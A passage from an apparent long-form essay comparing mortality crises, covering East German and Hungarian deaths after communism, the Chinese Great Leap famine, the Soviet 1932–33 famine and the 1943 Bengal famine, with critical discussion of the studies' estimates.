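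East German employment fell from nearly 10 million in 1990 to 6 million in 1993, a loss of about 40%, and did not recover in the following years, according to Evers and Schulze Böing. The European Union's Employment Observatory gives a loss of more than three million jobs. Official unemployment figures missed many of those who had lost jobs, because they had moved west or joined government job schemes. *The Mortality Crisis in East Germany* (Riphahn and Zimmermann, 1998) cites a corrected unemployment rate of more than 40% in 1992.

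East Germany had mass job loss after 1989, but deaths among men rose only briefly. This suggests that losing a job is not enough on its own to cause deaths on the Russian scale.

### The rise in men's deaths, 1989 to 1991

Death rates of men aged 15 to 50 in East Germany rose by an average of 29.7% between 1989 and 1991. Riphahn and Zimmermann's summary describes increases of up to 30% in some age groups, but their figures include a rise of about 40% among men aged 25 to 29, from 1.2 to 1.7 deaths per 1,000. Women's rates rose much less, and the increase disappeared after 1991.

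The percentages are high partly because few young men die in normal times. Riphahn and Zimmermann cite an estimate that 3,861 more men died in 1990 than would have at 1989 death rates, and 2,060 more in 1991. Men's life expectancy fell by 0.9 years in 1990, far less than in Russia. By 1992 it had recovered to within a month of its 1989 level.

The rise does not seem to have been a statistical artefact, although the state that collected the figures was dissolving and large numbers of people were leaving. If healthy young people emigrated, the death rate among those who stayed would rise even if nobody's risk had changed, but the number of deaths would not rise, and it did. *The Transition's Mortality Crisis in East Germany* (Riphahn and Zimmermann, 1997), an earlier version of the study, gives 91,091 male deaths in 1989 and 94,654 in 1990. Unregistered departures would have made the rates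 look too low, because the deaths would have been divided by too large a population. Grigoriev and Pechholdová (2017), in *Health Convergence Between East and West Germany*, recalculated the rates with revised population figures and found almost no difference.

Riphahn and Zimmermann also considered whether deaths only appeared to rise because the old regime had hidden some of them. They rely on the demographer Nicholas Eberstadt, who judged that East German records of adult deaths had been nearly complete since the mid-1960s. The regime concealed some causes of death, including liver cirrhosis, but this did not change the total. The two economists also collected figures from five eastern states and six cities, and looked for a rise in 1990 followed by a fall in 1992 or later. Most age groups of men fitted this pattern, with the city of Gera as the main exception.

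The reasons these men died are harder to establish. Grigoriev and Pechholdová attribute 0.42 years of the 0.9-year fall to external causes, 0.27 to heart disease and 0.15 to digestive diseases, which include cirrhosis. Many of the external deaths happened on the roads. East Germans had gained access to cars they could not buy before, and drove them on poorly maintained roads. Men's deaths in traffic accidents rose from 1,332 to 2,197 in one year, which accounted for about a quarter of the increase in all male deaths. Suicides fell slightly.

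Riphahn and Zimmermann attribute the spike in deaths to stress from economic uncertainty. Their evidence on individuals comes from a household survey that measured satisfaction with health, not deaths, and poor health can cause worry as well as result from it. Job loss is also a poor explanation for the spike because most of the rise in deaths came in 1990, and men's life expectancy was already recovering in 1991 and 1992 while employment kept falling. Unemployment rose more among women, whose death rates barely changed. Fear of losing a job, general upheaval and the new cars fit the timing better than unemployment does.

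In 1994 the death rate was still about a quarter above its 1989 level among men aged 40 to 44, and 12 to 16% above it among men in their thirties. The foreword to the 1997 version says that rates remained 10 to 20% higher for all men aged 25 to 60, but the study's table shows men over 50 dying at lower rates than in 1989. The foreword also argues that labour-market policy could have prevented the deaths, but the study did not test this.

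### What closed the gap with West Germany

*The importance of regional availability of health care for old age survival* (Vogt and Vaupel, 2015) reports that between 1990 and 2009, life expectancy rose by 7.4 years for East German men and 6.3 for East German women, compared with 5.1 and 3.5 for West Germans. The gap shrank from 3.4 years to 1.1 for men, and from 2.7 years to almost nothing for women.

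Public money paid for much of the change in living standards. The Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research's *Effect of the fall of the Berlin Wall* (2014) reports that yearly social insurance spending per East German was about 2,100 euros before the Wall fell and about 5,100 euros in 2000. Vogt and Kluge (2015), in *Can public spending reduce mortality disparities?*, estimated that each euro spent on pensions and health care added three hours of life expectancy on average. They fitted separate linear regressions for East and West to spending and mortality from 1980 to 2000, including only people over 65, for whom emigration and education matter less. A euro spent on health care reduced mortality 2.5 times as much as a euro spent on pensions.

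The estimate leaves most of the gain in East German life expectancy unexplained. At three hours per euro, an extra 3,000 euros a year gives 9,000 hours, or about one year, but life expectancy rose by almost four years over the period. The calculation is rough, since the estimate concerns people over 65 and the spending figures cover everyone. The method is also weak, because spending and life expectancy both rose after 1990, as did the supply of fresh vegetables and the quality of housing, and a regression on some twenty yearly figures can't separate their effects.

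In 1990 East German doctors performed 13 angioplasties (operations to widen blocked heart arteries) per million people, against 527 in the West. By 1999 the eastern figure was 1,612. The new equipment reached university hospitals first, so Vogt and Vaupel could better test the effect of medical care by comparing towns that had a university hospital with the rest of East Germany. Before reunification, life expectancy had differed little between them. Afterwards, remaining life expectancy at age 65 rose by 4.7 years for men in the university towns and 3.9 years for men elsewhere. For women the gains were 4.5 and 4.4 years, though women in the university towns caught up with the West sooner.

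This is reasonable evidence that modern medicine helped, especially among men. But most of the gain also occurred in places that got the equipment later, and the catch-up began before most East Germans had access to the equipment.

Newer research attributes more of the East's gains in life expectancy to pensions. *Closing the life expectancy gap* (Simpson, Albani and colleagues, 2024) followed 15 German states from 1994 to 2020 and compared changes within each state. A 10% rise in social security benefits was associated with 1.05 more months of life expectancy for men in the East than in the West, and 0.57 more for women. Pensions accounted for most of this association. The number of machines for imaging blood vessels, which the study used as a proxy for medical care, showed no such association.

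The data begin too late to settle the question, because benefits per person in the East had already overtaken those in the West by 1995. Benefits also had no clear effect on men's life expectancy at 65, where higher pensions should have helped most. Simpson and colleagues also dismiss alcohol as an explanation because its association with life expectancy was negative. That seems mistaken, because alcohol-related traffic injuries fell in the East after the mid-1990s, and a fall in something harmful would raise life expectancy. The additional association with men's life expectancy in the East was 8.8 months per standard deviation of these injuries, compared with 2.4 months for benefits.

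### Who gained, and who did not

Most of the added years of life went to people who had no job to lose. The Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research's *Longer life thanks to reunification* (2014) attributes 60% of men's gains and 85% of women's to people over 60. Men aged 40 to 60 contributed another 30% of the male gain, so men of working age did eventually live longer, but they did not catch up with West German men. Vogt and Vaupel found that men under 65 fell a further 0.7 years behind between 1989 and 1991 and hardly recovered the loss. Living in a town with a university hospital made no difference to them.

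This weakens London's reading of East Germany as a case in which income transfers prevented deaths from job loss. The best evidence on transfers concerns pensioners, and none of these mortality estimates follows individual workers after a layoff. It is still plausible that benefits protected the unemployed, because so many people lost work and so few died, but the studies of pensions and hospitals don't test that.

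The crisis may also have harmed people who were too young to work. Population Europe's *The post-reunification economic crisis in East Germany and its long-term health effects* summarises research by Bister and colleagues on the health of Germans born between 1973 and 1989 when they were aged 17 to 30. East German women had worse mental health than West German women, especially if their parents had been unemployed during the crisis. The researchers found no difference in men's mental health or in the physical health of either sex. East and West Germans of that generation also differed in other ways, so the link with parents' unemployment is better evidence of the crisis's effect than the overall gap is.

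### Fifty-two Hungarian towns

Hungary also lost a large share of its industrial jobs, but it had no equivalent of West Germany to pay for its transition. Hungarian men's life expectancy fell by 1.5 years between 1988 and 1994. In *Deindustrialization and the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis* (2021), Scheiring, Azarova and colleagues examined whether more men died in the towns that lost the most industrial jobs. The team included King, Stuckler and McKee, who had earlier argued that Russian privatisation raised mortality.

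The researchers selected 52 towns of between 5,000 and 100,000 people, all outside the Budapest area, where industry had provided more than 30% of employment in 1989. In 2014 and 2015, interviewers asked residents about their parents, siblings and male partners, as in the study of Russian one-company towns. This produced records of 42,800 people, 24,377 of them men. The researchers measured job loss as the fall in manufacturing, mining and construction jobs between 1989 and 1995, relative to the town's population. The average fall was 41%. They classed a fall of 50% or more as severe, which applied to 16 towns, and classed the other 36 as moderate.

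Men in the severe group had 21.4% higher odds of dying between 1989 and 1995. This estimate adjusts for age, education, smoking, drinking and marital status, and for the town's size, age structure, unemployment and initial death rate. Adjusting only for the personal characteristics gave 12.6%. There was no significant difference for women.

Official death registers gave a similar result. In the same 52 towns, each additional percentage point of industrial job loss was associated with 1.74 more male deaths a year per 100,000 inhabitants. A town with the average loss would have had about 71 more male deaths per 100,000 a year than a town with no industrial job loss.

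To check whether the towns had differed all along, the researchers repeated the analysis for 1985 to 1988. Men in the towns that later lost the most jobs already had 7.7% higher odds of dying. The difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an earlier gap of 20% or more. The register analysis is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares each town with itself over time. The study shares the other weaknesses of its Russian counterpart, including reliance on relatives' memories of events two decades old, and the researchers warn against treating the associations as causal.

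### The comparison with Russia

Scheiring and colleagues used official figures for 1991 to 1999 from 514 towns in European Russia, with 20.9 million inhabitants. Each percentage point of industrial job loss was associated with about 0.52 more deaths per 100,000 people. The median town lost 39% of its industrial jobs relative to population, which implies about 20 more deaths per 100,000, an increase of less than 2% on a death rate of roughly 1,200.

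The figure may be too low. The Russian data combined men and women, which diluted any effect on men. Russian firms also kept workers employed while delaying or cutting their pay. Between 1990 and 1993 industrial output fell by 35% but industrial employment fell by only 9%, so a count of lost jobs misses much of the hardship. Job loss was also associated with more drinking, which is one way it could have raised mortality. Even so, these results do not support the claim that the loss of industrial jobs caused most of Russia's deaths.

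The paper's most important argument is that Hungary's social and economic policies made its crisis much milder than Russia's, even though Hungary lost more industrial jobs. Unemployed Hungarians received 70% of their previous gross earnings for the first six months, and benefits could last up to two years. The government also moved many people into early retirement and privatised more gradually than Russia. In Russia, only 12% of the unemployed received any help in 1992, and the average benefit in 1993 was 12% of average pay.

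The working paper overstates job losses in both Hungary and Russia. It puts the fall in Hungarian manufacturing employment between 1987 and 1995 at 53%, which appears to be the sum of the yearly percentage changes. Its own table shows a fall from 1.45 million to 0.85 million, or 41%. The Russian figure, for industrial employment from 1987 to 1999, should be 38% instead of 46%. But from 1989 to 1995, when most of the deaths occurred, Hungary still lost about 38% of its manufacturing jobs, while Russia lost about 22% of its industrial jobs.

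The study did not measure the effect of Hungarian policy. Its closest evidence was that men's odds of dying were 1.7% lower for each additional percentage point of registered unemployment in their town. The study suggests this may reflect the benefits that registered people received. Otherwise, the argument rests on comparing two countries that differed in many other ways, including drinking habits. The 2021 version said that policies "seem to have offset" Hungary's greater job loss. The abstract of the published version, *Deindustrialisation and the post-socialist mortality crisis* (Scheiring, Azarova and colleagues, 2023), drops "seem", though it describes the same samples of towns.

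### Job loss and mortality across the region

Within Central Europe, the countries that lost more jobs had worse mortality. Total employment fell by 22% in Hungary between 1989 and 1995, 12% in Poland and 1% in the Czech Republic. The pattern does not hold when the comparison includes East Germany and Russia.

| Country | Fall in total employment | Men's life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| East Germany | About 40% (1990–93) | Fell 0.9 years in 1990, recovered by 1992 |
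| Hungary | 22% (1989–95) | Fell 1.5 years, 1988–94 |
| Poland | 12% (1989–95) | Fell about a year, then rose from the early 1990s |
| Russia | 12% (1989–95) | Fell 6.6 years, 1989–94 |
| Czech Republic | 1% (1989–95) | Rose from the early 1990s |

Poland and Russia lost the same share of their jobs, but men's life expectancy fell several times more in Russia. East Germany lost more than three times that share, and men's life expectancy there recovered within two years. Job loss is therefore a poor guide to deaths when countries differ in wages, benefits, public order and the price of vodka. It may still be dangerous where those conditions are similar, as they were across the Hungarian towns.

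### Copying East Germany without a rich partner

No other post-communist country could have paid for what East Germany received. Simpson and colleagues put the investment at £70 billion a year for 25 years, or more than £4,000 a year for each of about 16 million people. East German pensions rose from about 40% of the western level to match it within ten years. West Germany also provided a working legal system and health insurance, and East Germans could move west for work.

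How much difference this made depends on the baseline. Tobias Vogt of the Max Planck Institute projected that without reunification, life expectancy in 2011 would have been 6.2 years lower for East German men and 4.2 years lower for women. That projection assumes East Germany had survived, with men gaining less than ten months of life expectancy in two decades. Countries that left communism without investment on this scale are a more useful comparison. Grigoriev and Pechholdová note that mortality also fell in the Czech Republic, Poland and Slovenia, though more slowly. They found that East German mortality had begun to improve in the 1980s, and they credit part of the later progress to a healthier diet, which came with open markets rather than western subsidies.

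The western money probably made the improvement faster, particularly for pensioners, but a country could avoid a crisis like Russia's without it. Hungary, a much poorer state, could afford unemployment benefits and early retirement. Such measures require a government that can collect taxes and employers that pay wages. Russian workers who lost their jobs were entitled to three months' pay from their employer, then 75% of their wage for three months and smaller shares for another nine. But firms often put workers on unpaid or partly paid leave before dismissing them, so the benefit was usually based on a very low final wage.

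## China, 1959 to 1961: famine during forced industrialisation

In China, at least 16 million people, and probably many more, died of hunger and its effects between 1959 and 1961, during the Great Leap Forward, a government campaign to industrialise the country within a few years. The government controlled grain from the field to the kitchen, so its decisions determined who ate. By contrast, few of the Russians who died in the early 1990s were short of food.

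### From record harvests to empty kitchens

In 1953 the state made itself the only legal buyer and seller of grain. It merged family farms into collectives, and in the autumn of 1958 it merged the collectives into much larger people's communes. Peasants could not leave, earned no wages and ate in communal kitchens. The state also banned private stores of grain, so families had no reserves if food ran short.

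The government then moved workers out of farming. Lin and Yang report in *On the Causes of China's Agricultural Crisis and the Great Leap Famine* that 41 million people, about a fifth of the farm workforce, left agriculture between 1957 and 1958. About 17 million of them made iron and steel or did other heavy industrial work in the countryside, and nearly 16 million went to the cities.

*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how local officials competed to report miraculous harvests. In November 1957 the Communist Party leader, Mao Zedong, had announced that China would overtake Britain within fifteen years. Over the following months he attacked cautious colleagues and promoted enthusiastic ones. In June 1958 a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat yield equal to 15 tonnes per hectare. By September a report from Guangdong had put a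 rice yield at about 450 tonnes per hectare, when the national average for grain was about 1.6 tonnes.

Senior leaders knew that these reports were exaggerated, but not by how much. In November 1958 the vice-premier in charge of agriculture told Mao that the harvest was 425 million tonnes after allowing for exaggeration, or 375 million in the worst case. Later recalculation put it at 200 million.

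The government planned for 1959 as if it had a surplus, and cut the area sown with grain by nearly 10%. Total grain purchases rose from 51.8 to 64.1 million tonnes, while the harvest fell from 200 to 170 million. Net exports reached a record 4.2 million tonnes in 1959 and were still about 2.7 million in 1960. A healthy diet for a population with China's mix of ages required roughly 190 kilograms of grain per person a year, so the 1959 exports could have fed about 22 million people for a year.

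The best chance to change course came in July 1959, when the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap at a party meeting in Lushan. Mao purged him, and frightened officials went on reporting good harvests. Villages ran out of stored food in early 1960, and deaths peaked that spring. Mao did not receive graphic reports from Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where at least a million people had died, until October 1960. In 1961 the government imported 5.8 million tonnes of grain, up from 66,000 the year before. It also sent workers back to their villages and let families cook for themselves and grow some of their own food again.

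Most of the victims seem to have died of starvation, which is unusual because infectious disease causes most deaths in most famines. Ó Gráda (2011) suggests in *Great Leap into Famine* that earlier vaccination campaigns and controls on migration may have limited epidemics.

### Why estimates of the toll range from 16.5 to 45 million

Demographers could not study the famine properly until China released census and survey data around 1980. Ansley Coale then estimated 16.5 million excess deaths, Peng Xizhe 23 million, and Basil Ashton and colleagues 30 million. The historian Cao Shuji later estimated 32.5 million from local gazetteers. According to History News Network, the journalist Yang Jisheng estimated that 36 million people starved and another 40 million were never born. Adding those two figures together, as some writers do, overstates the death toll because it counts missing births as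 deaths. Couples had also only postponed some of those births.

The historian Frank Dikötter's figure of at least 45 million is the highest of the well-known estimates. *Tombstone*, in the London Review of Books, puts it ten million above most experts' estimates but calls it "not preposterous", and ChinaFile's *Who Killed More* calls it as plausible as Yang's. Ó Gráda is much more critical. Dikötter raised Cao's 32.5 million by about half because party archives recorded more deaths than the gazetteers did. The archives did not separate famine deaths from ordinary ones, so the result depends heavily on how many ordinary deaths are assumed.

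Dikötter assumed a normal death rate of 10 per thousand a year. Ó Gráda thinks this is implausibly low, since the rate was probably about 25 just after the 1949 revolution and could hardly have fallen so far in under ten years. China had roughly 630 million people, so raising the baseline by one death per thousand lowers the estimated three-year toll by about 1.9 million. A baseline of 15 instead of 10 would lower it by more than nine million.

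Unregistered deaths have the opposite effect. Fan and colleagues compared uncorrected official death rates with those of 1955 to 1957 and got about 16 million excess deaths for 1959 to 1961. That is probably too low, because local officials hid deaths and the registers were incomplete. But the registers also missed deaths in normal years, so a researcher who corrects the famine count for missing deaths but not the baseline will count some ordinary deaths as famine deaths. The demographers' range of about 18 to 32.5 million is therefore safer than Dikötter's figure, though its low and high ends differ by more than 14 million deaths.

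### Enough grain on average

The 1959 harvest was poor but, by one estimate, large enough to feed everyone. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, compared grain supplies with food needs in 19 provinces. They estimated that people needed an average of 1,871 calories a day for heavy work and healthy growth, and 804 to stay alive. After the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, villages still had an average of 2,329 calories of grain per person per day. For a famine to occur, supplies must therefore have varied greatly among villages. Official provincial death rates for 1960 ranged from 10 per thousand in Jilin to 54 in Sichuan and 69 in Anhui.

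During the famine, more people died in places that normally produced more food. A province with 10% more grain per head had about 1.4% more deaths, whereas in ordinary years grain output per head had no clear relationship with a province's death rate. Because officials had falsified harvest figures, the researchers estimated output from weather, soil, land area and rural population. They also checked 511 counties using the 1990 census, which shows how many people born in each year had survived. Counties with better conditions for growing grain had fewer survivors born in the famine years.

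Famines in market economies usually show the reverse pattern, since people who live near plentiful food can get it more easily. Meng and colleagues attribute the Chinese pattern to how the state set grain quotas. Planners estimated each region's next harvest from past ones, often two or more years earlier, and fixed the quota in advance. They aimed to take nearly everything above what the villagers needed, so productive regions gave up a larger share of their grain.

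The paper illustrates the effect with two farming regions and a city, each needing 100 tonnes of food. A normal harvest is 250 tonnes in region A and 170 in region B, but one year in five, both harvests are 20% smaller. The planners know these odds, so they expect an average of 240 tonnes from A and 163 from B, and set quotas that would give all three places equal amounts of food. The last row of the table shows the result if they could recalculate the quotas after a poor harvest.

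| Tonnes (rounded) | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 240 | 163 | 0 |
| Fixed quota | Gives 106 | Gives 29 | Receives 134 |
| Food left after a normal harvest | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Poor harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Food left after a poor harvest | 94 | 107 | 134 |
| Food left if planners recalculate | 112 | 112 | 112 |

Even the poor harvest totals 336 tonnes, enough for all three places. But A, the best farming region, is left with less than it needs, while people in the city eat as usual. A 20% fall reduces A's harvest by 50 tonnes and B's by only 34, and the quota stays the same despite these losses.

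A shortage of 6% would not by itself kill a tenth of a population, but false reports make the same mechanism far more dangerous. If planners believed exaggerated harvest reports and took another 30 tonnes from A, a poor harvest would leave A with 64 tonnes for people who need 100.

Meng and colleagues estimate that the quota system accounts for 32 to 43% of famine deaths. They compared the deaths their model predicts with those it predicts if every harvest had matched the planners' expectations. Nobody has the planners' actual expectations for each province, so the researchers estimated them by projecting older harvests forward at recent growth rates. The percentages are therefore rough, but the underlying pattern appears in both the provincial and the county data.

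### How far did output fall?

According to official figures, the grain harvest fell 28% in two years, from 200 million tonnes in 1958 to 170 million in 1959 and 144 million in 1960. Most economists use these figures, and Lin and Yang find them broadly consistent with independent estimates. Ó Gráda is less confident in them. If the figures still contain some of the exaggeration from the Great Leap Forward, or count grain before husking, China had much less grain to spare than it seems.

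Meng and colleagues' calculation leaves little room for such errors. They assume that all the grain villages kept was available to eat, though villages also needed some for seed and animals. If true supplies were a fifth lower, the average villager would have had about 1,860 calories a day, slightly less than heavy work requires. That is still far above their survival threshold of 804, but the threshold is doubtful. They based it on 900 calories a day for a working man, and admit that there is little evidence on how much food people need to stay alive.

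Their reconstructed harvests also leave out any damage that the Leap did to farming, because the researchers used years outside the Leap to estimate how weather, land and labour affected output. If that damage was greatest in productive provinces, those provinces had less grain than the method implies. The researchers checked for this and found that, if anything, productive provinces had followed the Leap's policies less zealously.

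Ó Gráda had earlier found that the famine hit hardest in poor regions and where the harvest fell most. Proxies for these two factors explained about half the variation in excess deaths among provinces. This does not necessarily contradict Meng and colleagues, because a region can grow a lot of grain and still be poor. But Ó Gráda gives the size of the harvest failure a larger role than they do.

Researchers disagree about why farm output fell. The government blamed the weather, and Y. Y. Kueh, who studied crop damage, attributed most of the shortfall in 1960 and 1961 to drought and floods. Natural disasters hit about 15% of the sown area in 1959 to 1961, twice the share of the previous three years. But they hit 13% in 1962 and 1963, when production was recovering, so weather alone is a poor explanation. Lin and Yang emphasise peasants' loss of the right to leave the collectives, which they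 think destroyed the incentive to work hard. Moving labour and land to other uses must also have reduced the harvest.

### Feeding the cities first

City residents had a legal right to a grain ration, while peasants got whatever was left after the state took its quota. In Amartya Sen's terms, they had different entitlements to food. *Food Availability, Entitlements and the Chinese Famine of 1959-61* (Lin and Yang, 2000) tested the effects of this urban bias and of the fall in food supply, and found that both had raised death rates.

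In data from 28 provinces, a 10% higher rural share of the population was associated with a 6.4% higher death rate during the famine, and a 10% fall in grain output per head with a 4.7% higher one. Neither factor explained differences in death rates between provinces in normal years. The rural share is a crude measure of urban bias, since rural provinces could also have had worse roads or clinics, but the study did allow for permanent differences between provinces. Ó Gráda notes that in local records from Anhui, the urban death rate rose to 3.6 times its earlier level and the rural rate to nearly eight times.

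Provincial leaders also influenced how much grain left the villages. Sichuan sent the state 2.24 million tonnes in 1959–60 while its people starved. Guangdong exaggerated its 1958 harvest more than most provinces did, but it reduced the amount it had to send away, and its death rate peaked at only 15 per thousand. Exaggerated harvest reports were most deadly where officials then delivered the grain they had promised.

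Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, tried to show that career ambitions led officials to take too much grain. They compared provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with those run by alternate members, who ranked just below. Farley (2011) explains in *Displays of Loyalty* that full members had little hope of promotion because the next level up, the Politburo, had only about 20 seats, mostly held by veterans of the revolution. Alternates could still hope to become full members, so they had more reason to impress Mao. Kung and Chen reported that provinces under alternates took about 3% more excess grain, and that political rank explained 17% of the excess death rate.

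These numbers are no longer safe to use. The editors of the American Political Science Review warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that the article they had published may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. In *The Emperor Strikes Back*, Kung (2014) compared officials ranked close to the line between the two grades and again found a difference in how much grain they took. This design is better, but Kung also co-wrote the original article. The evidence that Mao rewarded enthusiasm and punished caution is much stronger than any estimate of how many deaths this caused.

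### The Soviet famine of 1932 to 1933

The Soviet Union had an earlier famine of this kind. Stalin's government forced peasants into collective farms from late 1929 and took their grain to pay for industry. About 7 million people died in 1932 and 1933, though estimates range from 5 million to 10.8 million. About 40% of the deaths were in Ukraine. Historians have long disputed whether the government targeted Ukrainians or Ukraine suffered because it was a farming region with a bad harvest.

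*The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) uses formerly secret records to reconstruct the harvest figures. Ukraine's grain harvest fell from 23.2 million tonnes in 1930 to 9.1 million in 1932, a far deeper fall than China's. The state still took 4.2 million tonnes, which left rural Ukrainians with about half a kilogram of grain each per day. They needed 0.78 kilograms, and would have had 1.01 if the state had taken none. The other Soviet republics had enough grain to feed themselves without Ukraine's.

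The researchers then compared 19 provinces of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. Among provinces with similar harvests, those with more ethnic Ukrainians had more deaths and lost more grain to the state. The researchers estimated that a wholly Ukrainian province would have had 51 more deaths per thousand people than one with no Ukrainians. The pattern also held within Russia and Belarus, which suggests that the bias depended on ethnicity and not only on which republic people lived in. They also estimated that famine deaths in Ukraine would have been 92% lower if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as everyone else.

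No records give deaths by ethnicity, so the study infers them from the ethnic make-up of each area's population. No one has found an order from Stalin to starve Ukrainians. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, who wrote the standard economic history of the famine, blame bad weather and a policy that hit productive regions hardest. If that were the full explanation, areas with larger or worse harvests would have had more deaths, whatever their ethnic make-up, but Markevich and colleagues found no such link. Their procurement figures are the best evidence of bias because those figures measure what the government did.

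Qian co-wrote both this study and the Chinese one, which had suggested that rigid quotas might also explain the Soviet famine. The later results weaken that suggestion and cast further doubt on the 804-calorie threshold, since half a kilogram of grain provides roughly twice that many calories, yet Ukrainian peasants died in huge numbers. In China, ethnicity had little to do with who died, and the victims included the peasants who had been Mao's main supporters.

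### False reports, and rulers nobody could remove

Fan and colleagues think Beijing's ignorance, rather than rigid quotas, prolonged the Chinese famine. They point out that the government had adjusted quotas before. After floods in 1954, it cut the amount of grain it took from Hubei province from 1.95 to 1.5 million tonnes and sent grain in.

To find out who knew about the famine, researchers compared two kinds of decision made between 1954 and 1966. Beijing decided how much grain each province sent elsewhere, while from 1958 provincial officials decided how much to sell back to their own villages. By 1959, provincial officials were selling back more grain where the famine was worse. Beijing did not start taking less from the worst-hit provinces until 1961.

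This is good evidence that provincial officials knew more than their superiors, but it does not prove that Beijing knew nothing. A rule introduced in 1958 based transfers between provinces on their 1957 levels, so the transfers might have been slow to change in any case. A few reports of shortages reached Beijing in 1959. The leaders told local officials to solve the problem themselves, and some months later the officials replied that they had done so.

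The leadership had removed the usual ways of checking such replies. It had closed the grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage, and it controlled the press. The head of the national statistics bureau advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their local leaders and to keep the true figures in case Beijing asked for them. When Mao finally wanted to know what was happening, he asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages. Ó Gráda accuses him of reckless miscalculation and "culpable ignorance", but not of deliberately starving people. Mao was to blame for his ignorance because he had punished those who tried to correct it.

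Better information could have saved many lives in China. Once the leaders accepted there was a famine, yearly excess deaths fell from about 10 million in 1960 to 2 million in 1961, even though villages had kept less grain per head from the latest harvest than from the one before. Deaths probably fell partly because the frailest people had already died, but imports, relief and private plots must also have helped.

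Stalin's government had better information but did not use it to save people. News of starvation reached Moscow after the poor harvest of 1931, but the government did not reduce its demands. Its aid to Ukraine in 1932 was about 15 grams per person a day. In January 1933, as deaths were rising towards their peak, the government closed Ukraine's borders to stop peasants from leaving.

The people going hungry in both countries had no lawful way to remove the leader responsible. Mao's colleagues pushed him aside after a party conference in 1962, but the famine was over by then. Four years later he launched the Cultural Revolution, partly to get rid of Liu Shaoqi, the colleague who had done most to end the famine.

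## Bengal, 1943: starvation through lost purchasing power

About two million people died in 1943 and 1944 in a famine in Bengal, a province of British India that covered present-day Bangladesh and the Indian state of West Bengal. Bengal's poor bought most of their rice in a market, unlike villagers in China, where the state later decided how much grain each village kept. In 1943, the poor in Bengal no longer earned enough to buy the rice they needed. Researchers still disagree about whether the province was also seriously short of rice.

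### How rice prices outran wages

Japanese forces took Rangoon, the Burmese capital, in March 1942. This brought the war to Bengal's border and cut off its imports of Burmese rice, which were a small part of what the province ate. To keep food and transport from an invader, officials removed about 40,000 tons of rice from three coastal districts and confiscated or destroyed boats that could carry more than about ten people. Fishermen and boatmen lost their livelihoods, and rice became more expensive to move. In October a cyclone hit the west of the province, and a fungal disease then spread through the rice crop. Officials estimated that the winter crop, by far the largest of the year, was 83% of its average over the previous four years.

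Demand was rising at the same time. The army was building on an unprecedented scale, and the government paid for much of the war by printing money. Sen (1981), in *Poverty and Famines*, calls the famine a "boom famine" because soldiers, builders and factory workers had more to spend and bid up the price of food. From 1942 the Indian provinces also banned exports of rice to one another. Winter rice cost 14 rupees per maund (37 kilograms) in Bengal and only about 6 in neighbouring Orissa, but traders could not legally bring Orissa's rice into Bengal. The central government allowed free trade among the eastern provinces in May 1943 but abandoned this policy in July.

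Farmers and traders had good reason to hold rice back, because its price had more than doubled within a year while borrowing cost about 7%. In Calcutta the wholesale price rose from under 14 rupees per maund in December 1942 to 37 the following August. By October, according to unofficial reports, buyers in Dacca were paying 105.

Wages rose far less than the price of rice. Sen used the log books of a farm and a dairy near Bolpur, in western Bengal, to track the daily pay of unskilled male labourers. It rose from 0.37 rupees in December 1941 to 0.50 in May 1943, while the price of rice rose more than fivefold. The amount of rice a day's pay could buy fell from about 2.4 kilograms to less than 0.6. Other village trades lost purchasing power too. By the summer of 1943, a barber could buy less than a fifth as much rice with the price of a haircut as at the end of 1941.

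### How many died, and who they were

The government's Famine Inquiry Commission estimated that about 1.5 million people died. Sen estimated roughly 3 million, and works such as *The 1943 Bengal Famine* (Gupta, 2025) still use that figure. Sen's estimate is probably too high. He had yearly death figures only for the west of the province and relied partly on an official estimate for the east. *The Demography of Indian Famines* (Maharatna, 1992) used registration reports for the whole of Bengal that earlier researchers had overlooked.

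The registers show about 1,263,000 more deaths in 1943 to 1945 than there would have been at the average level of 1941 and 1942. Sen had multiplied registered deaths by 1.51 to allow for those that nobody reported. The same correction gives:

1,263,000 × 1.51 = about 1.9 million excess deaths

Sen's total was higher for two main reasons. The official estimate for eastern Bengal assumed only 540,000 deaths in a normal year, when the registers imply about 790,000. The western figures also suggested that deaths stayed high for years after the famine, but in Bengal as a whole they were back to normal by the middle of 1945. Maharatna then allowed for the fall in death rates before the famine and got 2.1 million, or 1.8 to 2.4 million depending on how many deaths went unregistered. Dyson, in *Demographic Responses to Famines in South Asia*, also gives 2.1 million, but the two worked on the estimate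 together, so this is not independent confirmation.

Disease killed more of these people than starvation did. Starvation deaths peaked around September and October 1943, but total deaths peaked in December, when farmers were bringing in a record rice crop. Malaria killed the most people, and cholera and smallpox spread among hungry people who had left home to look for food.

Nobody recorded deaths by occupation across the province, so the best evidence comes from village surveys. The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis and two colleagues asked a fifth of the families in 386 villages how they had made their living before and after the famine. Sen used their results to calculate how many families in each occupation became destitute.

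| Occupation in January 1943 | Destitute by May 1944 |
|---|---|
| Fishing | 9.6% |
| Transport | 6.0% |
| Agricultural labour | 4.6% |
| Crafts | 3.8% |
| Trade | 2.2% |
| Peasant farming and sharecropping | 1.3% |

A smaller survey covered deaths more directly. In five villages in Faridpur, a badly hit eastern district, the famine wiped out 40% of agricultural labourers' families and 6% of those of peasants and sharecroppers. Five villages are too few to represent a province of some 60 million people, but both surveys found that labourers suffered more than these other groups. Sharecroppers were often as poor as labourers in normal times, but they received a share of the crop, which they could eat whatever its market price.

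### Endowment, exchange and entitlement

Sen built a general theory of famine on this difference. A person starts with an endowment, which is everything they own, including their ability to work. They can trade it for other goods or use it to produce them. Their entitlement is the set of all combinations of goods they could lawfully end up with. If prices are fixed and the person only trades, the set contains every combination that costs no more than their endowment would sell for. If no combination in the set includes enough to eat, the person must starve unless someone gives them food.

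For someone with only one thing to sell, this becomes a short formula:

food a person can buy = amount sold × its price ÷ price of food

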